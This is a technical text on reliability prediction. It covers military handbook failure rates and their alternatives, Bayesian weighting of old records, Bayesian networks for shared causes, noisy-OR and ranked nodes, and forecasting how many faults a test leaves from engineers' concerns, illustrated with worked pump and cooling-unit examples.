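The Department of Defense warned users never to assume that a prediction represents reliability in the field. It intended the handbook partly for comparing designs. Kosinski and colleagues still consider it useful for that, but Peter and colleagues say it is inaccurate even for that. A comparison seems safest when both designs use the same kinds of parts, because errors in the base rates then partly cancel. If one design uses newer chips, an outdated base rate could make the better design look worse.

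### The handbook today and its successors

The handbook's last technical changes date from February 1995. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995) states that the handbook is for guidance only, and that a contractor need not comply if a contract cites it as a requirement. A working group began a new revision in December 2007, but it has not replaced the 1995 text. A one-page notice, *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022), only validated the existing handbook.

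Engineers went on using it. VITA Technologies, a trade publication, reported a survey of 1,900 commercial electronic items, of which 437 had published, traceable predictions. The handbook was the source for 167 of these. Kosinski and colleagues, who come from the US space industry, write that it is still a common way to show that a satellite meets its reliability requirement, even though the industry knows that it gives incorrect failure rates. They describe several alternatives:

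| Source | Latest edition they list | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI/VITA 51.1 | 2013, reaffirmed 2018 | Adjusted quality factors for commercial parts | Falls back on the old handbook for anything it omits |
| 217Plus | 2015 | Can start from the field record of a predecessor system | Little used for spacecraft |
| Telcordia SR-332 | 2016 | Frequent updates, and rules for using test and field data | Designed for telecommunications equipment |
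| FIDES | 2022 | Covers commercial parts and severe environments | Needs details that an early design lacks |

All four still assume a constant failure rate. Kosinski and colleagues recommend handbooks only as a third choice, after in-orbit records and ground life tests. They suggest expert elicitation when the other sources are missing or not trusted. Their order makes sense for a part that has hardly changed, but if its technology has changed, a handbook figure for the current technology may be better than a flight record from before the change.

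### Databases that give a range

Some databases report a range of failure rates instead of a single figure. Examples are OREDA for the oil and gas industry, IEEE 500 for nuclear power stations, and EIREDA for European industry. Their compilers specify the equipment and its operating conditions in some detail, then show how much the failure rate still varies, often by using a lognormal distribution.

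This range describes real differences between installations, so more data should not make it shrink to a point. Suppose three sites each run their pumps for 10 million hours and record 50, 200 and 800 failures, or 5, 20 and 80 per million hours. An engineer at a fourth site should be prepared for a rate anywhere from roughly 5 to 80. If the compiler pools the records as evidence about a single rate, the result is 35 per million hours with a 90% range of about 33 to 37, which includes none of the three sites' rates. For this reason, Bedford and colleagues warn against updating these databases by a simple use of Bayes' rule.

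### How a long record can mislead

A similar problem arises when a team uses the record of one old system as the prior for its successor. Suppose the old system failed 100 times in a million hours, or 1.00 times per 10,000 hours, and the new one fails 3 times in its first 10,000 hours. With a gamma prior of a = 100 and b = 1,000,000 hours, the new estimate is

(100 + 3) / (1,000,000 + 10,000) = 1.02 failures per 10,000 hours.

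The three failures have hardly changed the estimate, which is correct if the two systems have the same failure rate. Three or more failures would then occur by chance about 8% of the time. But the prior also gives almost no probability to the new system having a substantially different rate. If its true rate is 3 per 10,000 hours, the team will need about a million hours of new operation before the estimate reaches 2 per 10,000. Bedford and colleagues point out that a team with more data on the old system will learn more slowly about the new one.

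One remedy is the scaling-down that NIST advises, which multiplies both the old failures and the old hours by a weight:

| Weight | Old record counts as | 90% range for the new rate, before the test | Estimate after 3 failures in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 failures in 1,000,000 hours | 0.84 to 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 10 failures in 100,000 hours | 0.54 to 1.57 | 1.18 |
| 1% | 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 0.05 to 3.00 | 2.00 |

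The rates are per 10,000 hours. At 1%, the old record and the new test cover the same number of hours, so the estimate is halfway between 1 and 3.

### Who should choose the weight

Wilson and Fronczyk let the analyst decide how much weight to give the older data. In their example, which uses invented data, a guided bomb works in 14 of 17 early tests and 12 of 14 later ones. Because the early tests were only partly realistic, they count the 17 as 7. By their formula, the estimated reliability is 0.81 if the early tests are ignored and 0.82 if they count as 7, although they print 0.85 for the second case. The weight matters little here because the old and new results are similar. They recommend repeating the analysis with other reasonable priors.

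They mention more complex models that set the weight using the data, but a short test doesn't provide enough data to do this reliably. In the example with 3 failures in 10,000 hours, the probability of getting exactly that result is about 6% with any of the three weights in the table. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about which weight is right, even though the estimate depends heavily on it.

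The choice of weight therefore has to come mainly from engineers who know what has changed. Few of them could say whether an old record deserves 1% or 10%, but they can say whether the new rate could plausibly be three times the old one. If it could, the table shows that 10% is too high. The analyst can ask them for a plausible range and work out the weight from it. The team should settle the weight before it sees the test results, because a supplier could otherwise hide three early failures by giving the old record full weight. A supplier whose product has a good record benefits from a high weight in any case, so someone independent should approve the choice.

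### Modelling the change between designs

Giving the old data less weight widens the range but leaves it centred on the old rate, even when the engineers expect the new system to be better or worse. It also doesn't show why the old data is in doubt. Bedford and colleagues think it is more appropriate to model the effect of the differences between the two systems, which only experts can assess.

The team can do this by going through the old failure modes and asking which persist, which disappear and which new ones the changes introduce. Here is an invented example for a pump with 100 failures in a million hours:

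| Failure mode | Old failures per million hours | Engineers' judgement | Forecast for the new pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing wears out | 40 | Persists, because the bearing is the same | 40 |
| Seal leaks | 35 | Persists, but twice as often in gritty water | 70 |
| Motor brushes wear out | 25 | Disappears, because the new motor has no brushes | 0 |
| Electronic motor drive fails | none | New | 30 |

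The total is 140 per million hours, or 1.4 per 10,000 hours. The old record gives the bearing's rate fairly precisely, but the engineers are much less sure about the seal and the drive. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.8 for the seal's factor of two and 30 for the drive's rate. The forecast then has a standard deviation of about 43, and nearly nine-tenths of its variance would remain even if the team knew the old rates exactly. Bedford and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the change will often outweigh the information in the old record.

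A gamma distribution with this mean and standard deviation carries about as much weight as a record of 10 failures in 74,000 hours. Three failures in the new system's first 10,000 hours would raise the estimate from 1.4 to about 1.6 per 10,000 hours. This estimate is lower than the 2.0 obtained with the 1% weight because the engineers have given reasons for relying on part of the old record.

REMM, the British aerospace method based on engineers' concerns, also compares old and new failure modes and uses the result to forecast how many faults an altered design will have. In a simpler version that Bedford and colleagues mention, experts estimate only how the MTBF of the whole system will change. That takes less time, but a reviewer can't tell whether an expected improvement depends on the brushes or the seal. However, engineers who list the modes can confidently remove an old failure mode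 while overlooking the one that will replace it.

### Pooling similar events

Some failures are so rare that even a long record contains none of them. Empirical Bayes methods help by estimating the prior from the records of a group of similar events. Suppose an operator has watched five kinds of valve fault for 100,000 hours each and counted 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9 occurrences. The average is 3, and the sample variance is 12.5. If all five had the same rate, chance alone would produce a variance of about 3, so most of the spread must come from differences between their rates. For a gamma prior, with time in units of 100,000 hours,

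variance = mean + mean²/a,

which gives a = 0.95 and b = a/mean = 0.32. The estimate for each fault is then (a + n)/(b + 1). The fault that never occurred gets a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 hours instead of zero, and the one that occurred nine times gets 7.6 instead of 9.

In Bedford and colleagues' version of the method, experts choose the events for each pool by judging which ones should have rates of a similar order of magnitude. The analyst then estimates the rates from the data. Making this judgement is less demanding for an engineer than estimating a failure rate. It also avoids Bedford and colleagues' objection to treating opinions as data, since the analyst doesn't have to model the experts' errors.

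The choice of pool can still change the estimates greatly. Suppose an expert decides that the fault with nine occurrences doesn't belong with the others. The remaining four faults average 1.5 occurrences, and their counts vary little more than they would by chance. The method therefore treats them as nearly identical and pulls each estimate strongly toward the average. The estimate for the fault that never occurred rises from 0.7 to 1.35, even though the expert removed the most frequent fault. As with the weight for an old record, experts should choose the pool for engineering reasons before they see the counts.

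A small pool also gives only rough estimates of a and b. The basic method treats these estimates as exact, which makes the final ranges too narrow. Hierarchical models account for the uncertainty by giving a and b their own probability distributions. Wilson and Fronczyk cite an analysis of the US Army's Stryker vehicles, in which each variant's failures also provided information about the others because they share a chassis or common parts. Even there, somebody first had to judge that the variants were similar enough to analyse together.

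## Representing shared causes in a Bayesian network

Some shared causes, such as a power failure, disable both pumps in the cooling unit at once. Others, such as a poor batch of seals from the supplier, only make failure more likely, and either pump may still run for years. Engineers can represent a cause of the second kind in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability table for each item. They can also use the network to work out how the failure of one pump changes the probability that the other will fail.

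### Nodes, arrows and tables

The nodes of a network stand for uncertain events or quantities. An arrow from node A to node B means that the probability of B depends on the state of A, and A is called a parent of B. By definition, the arrows never form a loop (Politecnico di Milano, *Bayesian Networks Lecture 28.04.2025 Part 1*, 2025). Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. To get the probability of a complete set of states, one for each node, the analyst multiplies the matching entries from all the tables.

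For the cooling unit, the team draws a node for the seal batch, with arrows to pump 1 and pump 2. Suppose the engineers give a 10% chance that the batch is poor.

| Seal batch | Probability | Each pump fails | Both pumps fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |

Averaged over the two rows, each pump has a failure probability of

(0.1 × 0.11) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.02,

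the same as in the fault tree. The probability that both fail is

(0.1 × 0.0121) + (0.9 × 0.0001) = 0.0013,

which is more than three times the 0.0004 for independent pumps. With the controller included, the unit's probability of stopping is 0.0023 instead of 0.0014.

For two pumps, a beta factor of about 0.047 would give the same 0.0013 probability that both fail. For three pumps, the beta-factor model gives a probability of about 0.00094 that all fail, because a shared failure disables every pump. The network gives 0.00013, because even with a poor batch each pump has an 89% chance of surviving. An engineer who knows how poor seals behave can tell which model is more accurate.

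Leaving out an arrow between the pumps is also an assumption, namely that once the team knows the state of the batch, the failure of one pump doesn't change the probability that the other fails. That would be wrong if the same careless technician fitted both seals, and the team would need to add a node for the technician. In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper from the 1980s, Henrion recommends treating a false assumption of independence as a sign of a hidden cause. Henrion built a network of about 30 nodes with a plant pathologist to diagnose root damage in apple trees. The pathologist had linked cold damage in an orchard to reports of cold damage in the region only through weather records. Both also depended on whether the cold had harmed trees in the region, and adding a node for that solved the problem.

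### What one failure reveals

Suppose pump 1 fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the batch is poor rises from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.11) / 0.02 = 0.55.

The probability that pump 2 will fail over the same period rises from 0.02 to

(0.55 × 0.11) + (0.45 × 0.01) = 0.065.

If pump 2 fails, the probability that the batch is poor rises to 0.93. If it survives the period, the probability falls only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52, because most pumps survive even with poor seals.

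Evidence for one cause can also make another less likely. When the team knows only that the unit has stopped, the probability that the controller has failed is 44%. A technician then finds that pump 1 is broken. With pump 1 broken, the unit stops if the other pump also fails (probability 0.065) or if the controller fails (probability 0.001), so the probability that the controller has failed drops to 1.5%. Fenton and Neil (2007), in *Managing Risk in the Modern World*, show the same pattern, known as "explaining away", with a man who is late for work. The most likely reason is that he overslept, until a colleague is also late and a train strike becomes more likely.

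### Translating a fault tree

A team that already has a fault tree does not need to start again. Bobbio and Portinale (2001), in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping fault trees into Bayesian networks*, show that any fault tree can become a network. In an earlier conference paper, Portinale and Bobbio, in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, give the rules:

1. Create one node for each basic event. A power supply that appears under both pumps in the tree gets a single node.
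2. Create one node for the output of each gate.
3. Draw arrows from the inputs of each gate to its output.
4. Give each basic event its failure probability for the chosen period, such as 1 − exp(−λt). For an AND gate, enter 1 in the table where all the inputs have failed and 0 everywhere else. For an OR gate, enter 1 wherever at least one input has failed.

The network then gives the same probability for the top event as a correct calculation of the tree. At this stage, it adds the ability to reason backward from a failure. Portinale and Bobbio demonstrate this on an industrial controller with three channels, which keeps working as long as two of them agree. After 400,000 hours, the probability that the controller has failed is 0.22. The probability of having failed is 0.106 for each digital input unit and 0.093 for each output unit. Once the controller is known to have failed, the order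 reverses, with 0.204 for each output unit and 0.172 for each input unit. The input side has more backup, so a broken input unit is less likely to be the reason for the failure. A technician who started with the parts that had the highest original failure rates would check the input units too early.

Engineers can then replace some of the zeros and ones with other probabilities. In one of Portinale and Bobbio's variations, the controller shares a spare power supply with other systems, and the spare is free 30% of the time. Losing both main supplies therefore stops the controller with a probability of 0.7 instead of 1. In another, a power supply can be working, dead or producing too much voltage, and excess voltage has a two-in-three chance of damaging a processor. An ordinary fault tree allows only two states for each event, so it needs awkward additions to represent a power supply with three.

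A fault tree can also represent the poor seal batch. The analyst adds the poor batch as a basic event and, for each pump, another event, "a poor seal causes a failure", with a probability of 0.101. A pump fails if both events occur, or if something else causes a failure, which has a probability of 0.01. The tree gives a probability of 0.0013 that both pumps fail, the same as the network. For two pumps and one cause, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. The network is more useful when several causes interact or when the team expects to enter evidence as it arrives.

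Wang (2007), in *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment*, combines fault trees, which model the hardware, with Bayesian networks, which model the human and organisational causes of its failures. When one cause affects several basic events, the calculation cannot simply multiply the probabilities of those events, because that would treat them as independent, which is the error the network was meant to remove. This arrangement seems sensible for a company whose engineers and regulators already know how to read fault trees.

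### How many numbers the tables need

A pump with one two-state cause needs two probabilities, one for each state of the cause. Every further cause doubles the number. With ten causes the table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and an engineer who filled in one row a minute would need 17 hours. Many rows would describe combinations that nobody has seen, such as a poor seal, gritty water and a bent shaft with the other seven causes absent.

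The noisy-OR method replaces the full table with one number for each cause. Let pᵢ be the probability that cause i, when present, is enough on its own to make the pump fail. The pump survives only if none of the causes present is enough. If these outcomes are independent, the probability of survival is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), so

P(pump fails) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where the product covers only the causes that are present. Ten causes need ten numbers.

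No list of causes is complete, so Henrion adds a base rate, p₀, for failures when none of the listed causes is present. An engineer who is asked how often pumps fail with poor seals will probably include these failures in the answer. The formula must then avoid counting them again for every cause:

P(pump fails) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × Π[(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀)].

Suppose the base rate is 0.01, and the probability of failure is 0.11 with only a poor seal and 0.06 with only gritty water. With both,

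1 − 0.99 × (0.89/0.99) × (0.94/0.99) ≈ 0.155.

The noisy-OR formula needs fewer probability estimates because it assumes that causes do not strengthen or weaken each other. If grit quickly destroys a poor seal, the true probability that a pump with a poor seal fails when grit is present might be 0.5. The chance of losing both pumps under those conditions would then be 0.25, about ten times the 0.024 given by the formula. The formula also cannot represent a filter that makes grit harmless, because adding a cause can only raise the probability of failure.

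Henrion compared noisy-OR with tables that the plant pathologist had filled in directly. For unwanted late growth after late pruning and a warm autumn, the pathologist gave a probability of 0.9 and noisy-OR gave 0.91. In a larger table, noisy-OR needed 5 numbers instead of 18 and differed from the pathologist's probabilities by at most 0.15. These results are encouraging, but they come from one expert on apple trees. A reliability team could check its own case by asking an engineer directly for the probability of failure under two or three combinations of causes where an interaction seems likely.

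Henrion shows that when reasoning from cause to effect, an error in the probability of the cause leads to a smaller error in the probability of the effect. For rare failures, even this smaller error can be large relative to the probability of failure. If the true chance of a poor batch is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the probability of losing both pumps rises by only 0.0012, but that nearly doubles it.

Reasoning from effect to cause can magnify errors, especially when the evidence conflicts. In the apple network, the weather made cold damage in the region 95% likely, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist had put the chance of no reports despite real damage at 0.025, which gave a 33% probability of damage. An estimate of 0.1 would have given 67%. In the cooling unit, the result is most sensitive to the failure rate with good seals. If that rate is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the probability of a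 poor batch after one pump failure is 0.38 instead of 0.55.

### Ranked nodes

Noisy-OR suits causes that are either present or absent, but engineers describe many influences on reliability by degree, such as how experienced the test staff are. If two parents and their effect each have five levels, the effect's probability table has 125 entries. *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, by Fenton, Neil and Caballero, describes how experts at a telecommunications company tried to fill in such a table by hand for a 50-node model for assessing the reliability of electronic components. The experts kept going back to change earlier answers, which often made the table worse. The finished table implied that, with average staff, improving the test process from "low" to "high" would make testing less effective.

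Ranked nodes generate the whole table from a few judgements. Each level becomes an equal slice of a scale from 0 to 1, so that "very low" covers 0 to 0.2 and "very high" covers 0.8 to 1. The experts choose a rule for combining the parents, a weight for each parent and a variance for the uncertainty that remains. For the test staff and the test process they chose a weighted average:

effectiveness of testing ≈ (3 × staff + process) / 4, with a variance of 0.01.

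If the staff are "very high" and the process is "very low", the midpoints of their slices are 0.9 and 0.1, and the weighted average is 0.7. The method spreads probability around this value with a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. It also allows for each parent's value being anywhere in its slice. The resulting probabilities for testing are about 64% for "high" and about 18% each for "medium" and "very high".

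An average is the wrong rule when a strength in one area cannot make up for a weakness in another. Excellent staff achieve little if they have no time to test. For such cases the experts can choose a weighted minimum, the smallest value over all parents i of

(wᵢxᵢ + the sum of the other parents' values) / (wᵢ + n − 1),

where n is the number of parents. With a weight of 3 for staff at 0.9 and 1 for testing effort at 0.1, the result is 0.5, or "medium", instead of 0.7. There is a matching rule for the maximum, and another that mixes the lowest and highest values.

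Fenton and colleagues estimate that ranked nodes would have cut six experts' combined work on one table from 72 hours to 6. The table, part of a model of nuclear software safety, had 324 entries. The experts gave 81 of them, and interpolation supplied the rest. With ranked nodes, they would have to agree on only seven settings. Fenton and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the resulting tables are more accurate, and they point out that the original table was "in no sense 'correct'" either.

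The ranked nodes method assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, that the uncertainty is the same for every combination of parents, and that the probabilities have a single peak. In *Technical properties of Ranked Nodes Method*, Laitila and Virtanen (2021) prove that, under these assumptions, the two most likely levels of the effect are always next to each other when all the nodes have the same number of levels. Ranked nodes therefore can't directly describe a seal that will either last for years or burst in the first week. Fenton and colleagues suggest adding an extra node for some cases with two peaks, and their software lets experts correct individual entries by hand.

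### Judging the quality of the work

Engineers often know more about how a supplier works than about how its new product will perform. A network can include this knowledge by adding earlier causes. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the seal supplier's inspection is weak. A weak inspection gives a 25% chance of a poor batch and a strong one gives 5%, so the overall chance of a poor batch is still 10%. The cooling unit's probability of stopping rises from 0.0023 to 0.0041 if the team learns that the inspection is weak, and falls to 0.0017 if the team learns that it is strong.

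In practice the team has only an auditor's report on the inspection. Suppose an auditor would criticise a weak inspection 80% of the time and a strong one 20% of the time. A critical report then raises the probability that the inspection is weak from 25% to 57%, and the probability that the unit stops to about 0.0031. The arrow runs from the inspection to the report because the quality of the inspection affects what the auditor writes. If the team reversed the arrow, it might wrongly conclude that improving the report would make the seals last longer.

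In *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1997) used the same approach for the assessors who advise on licensing safety systems in nuclear plants. Their network covers evidence such as the designers' reputation, commercial pressure and the documents that describe the system. In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) then completed the network's tables. For the largest table, they first asked which causes mattered most, built a smaller table for those, and treated the rest as small adjustments. They called the result a "first, unvalidated version". They hoped a network would expose reasoning that usually stays in an assessor's head, so that others could challenge it.

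### TRACS and military vehicles

The Transport Reliability Assessment Calculation System (TRACS) applies these ideas to whole vehicles. In *Using Bayesian belief networks to predict the reliability of military vehicles*, Neil et al. (2001) argue for using evidence about design and process capability before trials produce failure data. Britain's Ministry of Defence chooses between competing designs when it buys a vehicle. The defence company QinetiQ had assessed these designs by driving prototypes around test tracks and adding up predicted failure rates for the parts. Fenton and Neil, who helped to develop TRACS, consider such predictions too optimistic because they leave out the quality of design and manufacture.

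TRACS first uses a hierarchical model to estimate a new component's failure rate from the records of a family of similar components, such as gearboxes. It then combines these estimates into a distribution for the vehicle, using templates that match the vehicle's subsystems. As results arrive from prototype tests, system trials and pre-production vehicles, TRACS updates the distribution using Bayes' rule. At each stage, experts adjust the predictions for the competence of subcontractors, the quality of the risk analysis and design documents, and the skills and reputation of the staff. QinetiQ's engineers enter these judgements through a questionnaire.

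Experts' adjustments to a reliability forecast could count the same evidence twice. If the gearbox records come mainly from a careless manufacturer, they already include the effects of its carelessness. Lowering the forecast for the same manufacturer's poor quality control would then make it too pessimistic. The experts need to know whose gearboxes the records cover before they judge how the new gearbox's manufacturer differs.

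Fenton and Neil reported in 2006 that QinetiQ used TRACS routinely. The following year they wrote that it gave accurate predictions without track testing, and better ones than the old approach. They gave no comparison of forecast and actual vehicle failures to support this. They also had a commercial interest because they were senior officers of Agena, the company that worked with QinetiQ on the system. They do report that Philips tested related networks in 2004 and 2005 by comparing their forecasts of software defects with the results of 36 projects, and they put the accuracy at 93%. This gives some support to the general approach, but software defects turn up during testing, whereas a vehicle's reliability may take years to measure.

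### Open assumptions and private software

Fenton and Neil value Bayesian methods for making people state their assumptions. They add that a company can reuse those assumptions on its next project instead of losing them when an engineer retires. They also suggest, "perhaps controversially", that expert judgement could replace traditional reliability methods where collecting data costs too much. Bedford and colleagues welcome TRACS as an early example of the kind of model they had in mind. They agree that reuse matters in industries that develop products quickly, but note that slower industries have time to replace the experts' figures with operating data.

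Outsiders find it hard to judge how commercial systems work internally. TRACS gives its users a record of their assumptions, but an independent reviewer also needs the tables and formulas behind the questionnaire. Without them, a supplier may see that an assessor rated its staff "low" but not how many extra failures this rating adds to the forecast. A buyer who wants others to trust the result should ask for the right to publish the tables, or at least to show them to the companies being assessed.

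Writing assumptions down can also start an argument. Bedford and colleagues warn that agreeing on prior distributions is difficult when the parties understand what is at stake. Suppose the seal supplier and the customer accept every number in the cooling unit's network except the chance of a poor batch:

| | Supplier | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the batch is poor | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the unit stops | 0.0013 | 0.0035 |
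| Chance of a poor batch after one pump fails | 0.18 | 0.73 |

If the contract sets a limit of 0.002, the unit passes by the supplier's figures and fails by the customer's. Even after a pump has failed, the supplier can argue that the seals are probably good. But the network shows that the dispute is about the seals, so the two sides could settle much of it by testing a sample from the batch.

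## Forecasting faults from a list of engineering concerns

A list of concerns shows what might be wrong with a new design, but not how many faults to expect or when they will appear. Lesley Walls and John Quigley, of the University of Strathclyde, built a model that forecasts both. *Learning to improve reliability during system development* (Walls and Quigley, 1999) presented an early version, which they developed with an aerospace manufacturer. The model later became the statistical part of REMM.

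In this model, a fault is a weakness that will eventually make the product fail, and a concern is a possible fault. Bedford and colleagues share the objection that traditional predictions leave out design defects, flawed processes and human error. REMM and a similar framework called PREDICT start from engineers' concerns, which can include all three.

### What goes into the model

In *Point Process Model for Reliability Analysis of Evolutionary Designs*, Quigley and Walls (2002) consider a variant of an older product. Some of the variant's failures will come from inherited weaknesses, and others from faults that the design changes introduce.

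The engineers' concerns provide a prior for N, the unknown number of new faults. Because these probabilities assume no corrective action, the engineers don't have to guess how well later testing will work. Suppose the cooling unit's engineers have 16 separate concerns and give each a probability of 0.5. They then expect 8 faults. A common choice of prior is the Poisson distribution, which needs only this mean:

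P(N = n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

Here λ is the expected number of faults (8 in this case), not a failure rate. Walls and Quigley (2001), in *Building prior distributions to support Bayesian reliability growth modelling using expert judgement*, describe how to obtain such a prior and how to look for bias in the experts' answers.

F(t), the probability that a fault has caused a failure by time t, comes from past data. If a fault that has not yet caused a failure is equally likely to do so in any hour of running, F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/m), where m is the mean detection time. Engineers sort the faults into classes by root cause, because a loose connection may cause a failure much sooner than a slow chemical reaction. *Mixing Bayes and empirical Bayes inference* (Quigley and Walls, 2011) later extended the approach to combine observed failures with ones that engineers anticipate from the design changes.

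Inherited failures form a separate background process, whose rate comes from the older product's records. The background also includes "no fault found" events, in which someone reports a failure but technicians find nothing wrong. Quigley and Walls assume that these occur at a constant rate. Jones (2008), who worked on REMM, found that they made up 50% to 60% of all failures for the systems in an earlier database of electronic equipment.

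### How many faults a test leaves behind

Suppose the team tests the product for t hours and removes each fault when it appears, without introducing new ones. Each fault has the same probability F of appearing during the test, independently of the others. The probability that the test reveals j faults and leaves v hidden is the probability of j + v faults in total, multiplied by the binomial probability that exactly j of them appear:

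e^(−λ) λ^(j+v) / (j+v)! × (j+v)! / (j! v!) × F^j (1−F)^v.

The two (j+v)! terms cancel. Splitting e^(−λ) into e^(−λF) and e^(−λ(1−F)) then gives

[e^(−λF) (λF)^j / j!] × [e^(−λ(1−F)) (λ(1−F))^v / v!].

Both bracketed terms are Poisson distributions. The number of faults found has mean λF, and the number still hidden has mean λ(1−F).

With λ = 8, a mean detection time of 1,000 hours and a test of 1,000 hours, F is 0.632. The team can expect to find about 5.1 faults and leave 2.9. The chance that none remains is exp(−2.9), or about 5%. Reducing the expected number of remaining faults to 0.5 would take nearly 2,800 hours of testing in total.

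The same result gives the product's reliability. If background failures occur at a constant rate b, the probability of running for t hours without any failure is

R(t) = exp(−bt − λF(t)).

With b = 0.0001 per hour, the cooling unit's calculated chance of surviving its first 100 hours is 46% before the test and 75% after it, when 2.9 replaces 8 in the formula. Removing every new fault would raise the chance to 99%, and any further gain would have to come from reducing inherited failures.

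Modelling each class of fault separately shows which faults a test is bad at finding. In an example from Quigley and Walls, experts expect 4 vibration faults and 8 manufacturing faults. If vibration faults take 500 hours to appear on average and manufacturing faults take 2,000, a 1,000-hour test leaves about 0.5 vibration faults and 4.9 manufacturing faults undetected. The team might then inspect its manufacturing process before paying for more testing.

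### When the number of faults found changes nothing

The second bracket in the derivation doesn't contain j, so if λ and F are fixed, the team will forecast 2.9 hidden faults whether the test has revealed none or twelve. This is a serious weakness in a model meant for learning from tests. A Poisson prior with a fixed mean describes a design with a great many places where a fault could occur, each very unlikely to contain one and independent of the rest, so finding a fault in one place gives the team no information about the others.

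Quigley and Walls's 2002 paper also gives a formula for any other prior on N. With F known, the probability of v hidden faults after j have appeared is proportional to

P(N = j + v) × (j+v)!/v! × (1−F)^v.

A binomial prior suits a fixed list of n concerns, each with probability p. The expected number of hidden faults is then

(n − j) × p(1−F) / (1 − pF),

which falls with every fault found, because the team can cross a concern off the list. A negative binomial prior has the opposite effect. It arises when the team is unsure of λ and describes it with a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. The expected number of hidden faults is

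(a + j) × (1−F) / (b + F),

which rises with every fault found, because each one is evidence that the engineers' estimate was too low.

The team can also keep the Poisson prior and estimate the detection time from the test. Quigley and Walls (2003), in *Confidence Intervals for Reliability Growth Models with Small Sample Sizes*, developed this method for projects where engineers could judge how many faults a design had but not how quickly a test would reveal them. Their estimate of m solves

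m = [sum of the detection times + λt × exp(−t/m)] / j.

The numerator is the total time that faults have spent on test, including faults the team expects are still hidden. Because m appears on both sides of the equation, the analyst starts with a guess for m and recalculates until the value converges.

The table compares the four approaches for the cooling unit. The negative binomial prior has a = 4 and b = 0.5, so its mean is also 8. In the last column, the faults found took an average of 400 hours to appear.

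| Faults found in 1,000 hours | Hidden: Poisson, m fixed | Hidden: binomial, m fixed | Hidden: negative binomial, m fixed | Hidden: Poisson, m estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The choice hardly matters when the test goes as expected, but after ten faults the forecasts range from 1.1 to 4.5. The team can look for the reason by comparing the ten faults with its list. If all ten were on the list, the binomial forecast makes sense, since only six concerns are left. If nobody had thought of half of them, the engineers probably underestimated the total, and the negative binomial forecast is more believable. The last column keeps λ at 8, which assumes that the unexpected number of faults is due entirely to the test revealing faults quickly.

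### Checking the Poisson assumption against a list

A Poisson distribution fits a long list of unlikely concerns well, but engineers' concerns may be few and quite likely. A sample record in Walls and colleagues' paper contains one concern with a probability of 0.90, another with 0.80, and a third that occurs in three places with probabilities of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.50. Treated as five independent possible faults, these have a mean of 3.35. The chance that none of them is a fault is

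0.10 × 0.20 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 0.2%,

whereas a Poisson distribution with the same mean gives exp(−3.35), or 3.5%.

| Number of faults | Five independent concerns | Poisson with the same mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 35.8% | 22.0% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| More than 5 | 0% | 12.3% |

The Poisson distribution gives a 12% chance of more than five faults, even though the list contains only five concerns. A team could defend this as an allowance for unlisted faults, but no engineer has judged whether 12% is right. If the list had 100 concerns, each with a probability of 0.0335, the mean would be the same and the chance of no faults would be 3.3%, very close to the Poisson figure for no faults.

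The difference matters most when a test finds no faults. If 1,000 hours pass without a fault, and m is again 1,000 hours, the Poisson forecast is 1.2 hidden faults. The five independent concerns give 2.3, so a team that relied on the Poisson model might stop testing too soon.

Independence is also doubtful. The three occurrences of the third concern may have one cause, in which case either all three are faults or none is. If the probability that all three are faults is 0.55, the average of their individual probabilities, the mean number of faults is still 3.35, but the chance of no fault rises from 0.2% to 0.9%.

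### Updating each concern separately

A later version of the model drops the Poisson assumption and keeps a separate probability for every concern. *Sequencing reliability growth tasks using multiattribute utility functions* (Wilson and Quigley, 2015) and *Emulation of utility functions over a set of permutations* (Wilson, Henderson and Quigley, 2018) use it to plan tests. Engineers fill in an "efficacy matrix" with a row for each concern and a column for each test. Each cell contains the probability that the test will reveal the fault if it exists.

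Wilson and colleagues give a simplified example from an aerospace system. The engineers worried about temperature control, moisture getting in through a new material, parts that expand at different rates, voltage spikes, and solder residue in damp conditions. The planned tests were salt and fog exposure, vibration, electrical stress, and a highly accelerated life test. In a table with a row for each concern and a column for each test, an empty row means that no planned test can settle that concern.

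Suppose a concern has probability q and a test would reveal the fault with probability d. If the test reveals nothing, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

q(1−d) / (1 − qd).

For example, the cooling unit's engineers may give a probability of 0.5 that grit will make the seals leak, and believe that a trial in gritty water would have a 60% chance of revealing the problem if it exists. If the trial finds no leak, the probability of the problem falls to 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If a second, independent test with a 50% detection rate also finds no leak, it falls to 0.17.

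Such a matrix can show that even a long test programme will leave faults behind. In another illustration, Wilson and colleagues list nine possible tests and 15 concerns whose probabilities add up to 3.85. Multiplying each concern's probability by the chance that all nine tests miss it, then adding the results, gives about one remaining fault. No test has more than a 50% chance of revealing any particular fault, and some concerns have only three or four relevant tests.

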